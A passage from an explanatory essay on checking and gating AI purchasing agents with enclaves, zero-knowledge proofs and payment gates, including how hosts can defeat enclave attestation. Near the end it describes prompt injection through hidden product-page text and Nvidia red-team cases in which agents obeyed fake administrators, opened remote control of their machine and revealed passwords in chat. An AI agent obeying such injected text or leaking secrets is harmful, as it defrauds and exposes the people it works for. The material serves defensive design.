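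The firm can keep using the enclave's report for the rest of the trace. A host with a leaked key could still lie about which model ran or change the offers the model saw, so the firm might pay 465 euros for something that costs 350. The host could not hide a payment of 700 euros, because that figure would come from the bank.

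## Verifiable execution and tamper-proof execution

A proof that starts from the bank's statement lets the insurer check what the agent paid, but it does nothing to protect the agent while it runs. Checking a run and protecting it are separate things, and four terms help to keep them apart:

- Execution is verifiable if someone who does not trust the machine can check, from evidence, that a stated program produced a stated output.
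- It is tamper-evident if someone can detect interference afterwards.
- It is tamper-resistant if interference is difficult or expensive.
- It is tamper-proof if interference is impossible.

Engineers rarely claim that execution is tamper-proof. Smith (2011), in the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence*, writes that marketing departments like the word "tamper-proof", while the engineers who make the devices treat it as an aspiration. The engineers talk about tamper resistance, tamper evidence, tamper detection, in which the device senses an attempt, and tamper response, in which it reacts to that attempt.

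### What a standard for security hardware asks

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, is the US government's standard for devices and software that hold cryptographic keys. NIST is the US standards agency. The standard has four levels, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for makers of devices that use one of AMD's chips, summarises the physical requirements:

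| Level | What the device needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Signs that show tampering, and a covering that hides the inside |
| 3 | A hard case that detects tampering at its covers and doors and erases unprotected keys at once |
| 4 | The same detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately caused faults |

In an earlier draft of the standard, NIST (2009) described Level 4 devices as useful in places with no physical protection. A server with an enclave is much less protected against physical tampering than a Level 4 device. Its memory modules sit outside the processor, and an Intel or AMD attestation report has no field that records whether anyone opened the case.

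Tamper evidence also depends on who inspects it. NIST's draft describes it as an outward sign that the device's operator can see after a tampering attempt. The service company operates the purchasing agent, so it would be inspecting its own broken seal. The firm would need someone independent to visit the server, and Smith notes that seals are often easy to defeat.

NIST states in its 2019 standard that conformance does not ensure that a device is secure, and that the main goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Server enclaves do poorly by that test against their own operators. The DDRop device costs $159, so a host that makes 45 euros on each crooked order recovers the price after about four orders, not counting labour.

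### Protecting a run and exposing a false one

A zero-knowledge proof makes a run checkable but does not protect it. The host can still read the inputs, corrupt the memory or stop the program, but if the proof system is sound, the host cannot prove that a corrupted result is correct.

An enclave is designed to protect a program while it runs, and its report identifies that program. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticizes discussions of enclaves for confusing the isolation of the program, the attestation of which software is running, and a statement about who has custody of the hardware. The report provides only the attestation.

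The attestation report therefore looks the same whether or not an attacker has defeated the protection, as DDRop's debugging attack showed. Intel acknowledges that the WireTap and Battering RAM methods can attack SGX attestation keys. An enclave resists tampering, but it reveals only tampering that changes the measurement, such as loading another program at launch.

### What the host can do

In the table below, "prevents" means the host cannot take the action at all, "reveals" means the firm's checks fail if the host takes it, and "misses" means the checks still pass. The middle column assumes an attacker who can forge reports or change the enclave's memory at will.

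| What the host does | Enclave that holds | Enclave that the host has broken | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the computation | Prevents | Misses | Reveals |
| Replaces the program | Reveals | Misses | Reveals |
| Feeds in false inputs | Misses, unless the program checks their origin | Misses | Misses, unless the proof covers their origin |
| Leaves out actions | Prevents for actions the program takes; misses others | Misses | Misses, unless the proof starts from a complete outside record |
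| Runs the agent many times and keeps one result | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Delays the result | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Switches the machine off | No evidence arrives | The host can forge a report of a finished run | No evidence arrives |

The host can also profit from delay. Grigor and colleagues assume that the host may observe, delay or reorder an agent's outputs before passing them on. If a trading agent decides to buy, its host can buy first and then release the order. A nonce proves that a report is recent enough, but not that the host sent it promptly. The firm can set a deadline, but if the host misses it, the firm cannot tell a deliberate delay from a slow network.

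For this reason, Grigor and colleagues distinguish authenticating an agent's outputs, which their VET framework does, from what they call host-independent autonomy, in which the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means such as timing or suppression. They leave host-independent autonomy to future work.

The purchasing agent's five frauds correspond to these rows. An intact enclave that runs the model and checks its weights reveals a switch to the cheaper model, and so does a proof of the model's computation. Neither reveals the switch if another company makes it behind its API.

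Neither an enclave nor a proof detects the false price list unless the evidence also covers where the offers came from. An intact enclave prevents the host from paying 700 euros and recording 420 if the attested program makes the payment itself. A proof about the trace does not detect this fraud, because the trace records 420 and only a record from the bank contradicts it.

A host that has broken the enclave can commit all five frauds and still present a valid report.

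### Actions left out of the record

The second payment of 200 euros may be missing from the record because the host removed it or made the payment somewhere the record does not cover.

A hash chain like the one TRACE's gateway keeps exposes the deletion of entries from the middle of a record but not from the end, because the shortened chain is still consistent. For example, if the agent's program gets a signed report after every payment, the host can hand over the report made after the 420-euro payment and withhold the later one. The program should therefore write a closing entry when it finishes an order, and the firm should reject any record that lacks one.

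Payments made elsewhere are harder to catch. An employee with the payment account's password can send 200 euros by hand, bypassing both a zero-knowledge proof and TRACE's gateway. The firm can narrow this gap by giving the password only to the attested program, but a host that reads the enclave's memory can then copy the password and make payments that don't appear in any report.

### Ten genuine runs

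Better evidence about a single run does not help here, because all ten runs can be genuine. The host can also let the agent choose a supplier and, if it dislikes the choice, switch the machine off before the payment and start again. The abandoned runs leave no report and no entry at the bank.

An intact enclave makes this harder because the host carries only encrypted traffic and may not be able to see which supplier the agent chose until the payment has been made. To find out earlier, the host needs a side channel or an agent that returns its answer before anything irrevocable happens. If the purchasing agent only recommended a supplier and waited for the host to place the order, the host could read every recommendation and discard the ones it disliked. A host that generates a zero-knowledge proof on its own machine sees everything from the start.

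The firm can limit the damage by counting starts. Before its first model call, the program registers the order number with a counter or ledger outside the host's control, and the firm refuses orders with too many starts. Machines do crash, so the firm might allow one restart. In the earlier example, where the agent picks the favoured supplier in one run out of five, the limit changes the host's chances as follows:

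| Runs allowed | Chance that at least one picks the favoured supplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent |
| 2 | 36 per cent |
| 3 | 49 per cent |
| 10 | 89 per cent |

A system like Sable derives the model's random choices from a number that the firm can supply, so the host gains nothing by repeating the run. But the program has to fix its inputs, including one set of offers, before the host learns the number. Otherwise the host could try small changes to the wording of the prompt on its own machine until one led the model to choose the favoured supplier. The randomness beacon that Grigor and colleagues suggest as a defence against replayed proofs could also supply this number when the firm is offline.

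### When the evidence comes too late

Suppose the firm checks its evidence at the end of the month and finds that the proof for one order is missing, three weeks after the 700 euros left its account. The firm has a reason to complain, and perhaps to sue, but it will recover the money only if the service company is solvent, can be taken to court and cannot blame a crash for the missing proof. If the money was sent on a blockchain, there may be no one who can reverse the transfer. It may also be impossible to restore a deleted database or make a published secret private again.

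A gate is a component that carries out an action, such as a payment, only after checking that the evidence is valid. If the host withholds the evidence, the payment does not happen, so the host can no longer gain by losing records or switching the machine off after the money has moved.

A payment service can act as a gate by refusing instructions without a valid report or proof. So can a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Compressed proofs suit smart contracts because the proofs are short and many computers repeat the check.

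A key store, a service that holds secret keys, can either release the payment key to any enclave that presents the right measurement or keep the key and sign each payment itself after checking the evidence. If the enclave later fails and the host can read its memory, the host gets the key in the first design and needs no further permission to make payments, while in the second it must still satisfy the store for every payment.

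The evidence must be specific to the action. A proof that "the payment is within the limit" is little use unless it also specifies the amount, the recipient and the order. Otherwise the host could obtain a proof for 420 euros and attach it to a payment of 700. The thefts from Aztec Connect exploited this kind of gap between the transactions a contract had verified and those it acted on. The gate also has to mark each piece of evidence as used, or one valid proof could release the money twice.

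If the gate keeps its own running total for each order, it can reject the extra 200 euros, and a rollback can't reset that total, just as it can't reset the bank's monthly limit. But the gate can't detect runs that never reach it, so the host can still repeat the agent's choice of supplier beforehand.

A gate can require a zero-knowledge proof only when the action can be delayed while the proof is made, as an order for toner can. American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) says that these proofs take seconds to minutes to make, which suits checks before an action or background audits, but not trades that take milliseconds. The paper also describes an agent that proves to a supplier's agent, without revealing its full budget, that it may spend a certain amount. The supplier, acting as the gate, could still narrow down the firm's 500-euro limit by asking for proofs at 440, 470 and 490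 euros in turn, so the purchasing agent should answer only once per order.

If a gate accepts forged evidence, for example from someone who has stolen an attestation key, it makes matters worse in one respect, because the money leaves immediately and everyone has approved the payment.

### o1Labs' checkpoint

o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* proposes a gate built on zero-knowledge proofs. A person approves a policy, such as spending limits and permitted counterparties. The agent may propose anything, and every consequential action has to pass through an enforcement point, which checks it against the policy and refuses whatever falls outside. The enforcement point also produces a proof that it made the check correctly. If one agent hands work to others, their proofs combine into a single receipt that an outsider can verify.

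The company's example is an investment fund with a trading agent. An investor in the fund has set rules on how much the agent may hold and which companies it must avoid. The fund cannot show the investor its positions because the investor also backs its competitors, so today the investor has to accept the fund's own report. A receipt would show that the trades followed the rules without revealing the trades.

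o1Labs develops zero-knowledge software, and the article ends by saying that this is what the company is building for. It gives no timings or test results. It is nevertheless candid about when the method is excessive. According to o1Labs, a proof is worth its cost when someone who distrusts the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive, and several agents share the work. The firm's toner orders meet the first condition, and perhaps none of the others. Its bank already sees every amount and recipient, so the bank could enforce the 500-euro limit and the supplier list with no cryptography at all.

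The article also recommends that the person in charge approve the compiled policy, which is what the enforcement point applies, because a plain-language summary could differ from it. This is sound advice, but few office managers could read the compiled policy, so the firm would probably need the kind of auditor who signs a statement about an enclave's measurement.

The more serious problem is the phrase "every consequential action". The verifier learns only that the actions that passed through the enforcement point stayed in bounds, whereas o1Labs says the verifier learns that the workflow did. If the fund's staff can trade from another account, or the service company can log in to the payment service directly, anything they do that way has no receipt. The proof for the other actions is still valid, and the combined receipt does not show that anything is missing.

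The firm has to close the other routes itself. It can keep the money in its own account and instruct the bank to accept only payments that the gate has signed. If the service company pays from a pooled account and sends a bill, the firm can use the bill as the gate and refuse to pay any line without a matching receipt. In either case, the firm doesn't need to know what else the service company does on its servers.

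### A faithful run of a misled agent

The threat considered so far is a dishonest host, but an agent can also go wrong when the host is honest and all the evidence is true.

Suppose the approved supplier that charges 465 euros hides text in its product page telling purchasing agents that the cheaper offer has been withdrawn. The agent reads the page and pays 465 euros instead of 420. The measurement matches the approved program, a web proof shows that the page contained that text, the right model made the choice, and the payment is below the limit and goes to a listed supplier. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's computation would show that these weights and this input produce this decision. All of this evidence is valid even though the hidden text misled the agent.

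Attacks of this type are practical. Nvidia's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on agents by the company's security testers. The testers often got an agent to comply by claiming that they were debugging it or that they were administrators, and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine. Neither prompt instructions to avoid dangerous behaviour nor a second model that judged the first one's actions reliably stopped the attacks.

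Nvidia recommends fixed controls outside the model, including strict access rules, restricted network connections and secrets stored where the agent cannot reach them. A gate is one such control. It cannot stop the agent from being fooled, but it limits a fooled purchasing agent to 500 euros and the approved suppliers.

Even a correctly enforced rule can permit the harm it was meant to prevent. Many coding agents are allowed to run the standard command for installing software packages, and Nvidia's testers point out that an attacker who influences what the agent installs can use that command to run any code. A proof that the agent ran only permitted commands would still be valid. In another case, network restrictions kept the testers from sending an agent's passwords out directly, so they got the agent to reveal them in the chat. A proof that the machine made no forbidden connections would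 have been correct but would not have shown the theft.

American Express suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could let an agent show that its reasoning followed certain rules. o1Labs calls trying to prove that a decision was good a dead end. These views are closer than they sound, because the firm can turn part of its judgement into a rule. "Choose the cheapest offer from an approved supplier" is easy to check, and it would have stopped the 465-euro payment as long as the check used the prices in the offers and ignored the hidden text. The firm could add a list of toner cartridges that fit its printers.

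Each such rule also removes a choice that the agent might have made well. For example, the more expensive supplier may deliver the toner tomorrow, when the office needs it, and the cheaper one next week. For orders that the rules don't decide, the gate can require the signature of an employee who has seen the offers. The signature is evidence that the employee approved the order, but not of how carefully they read it.
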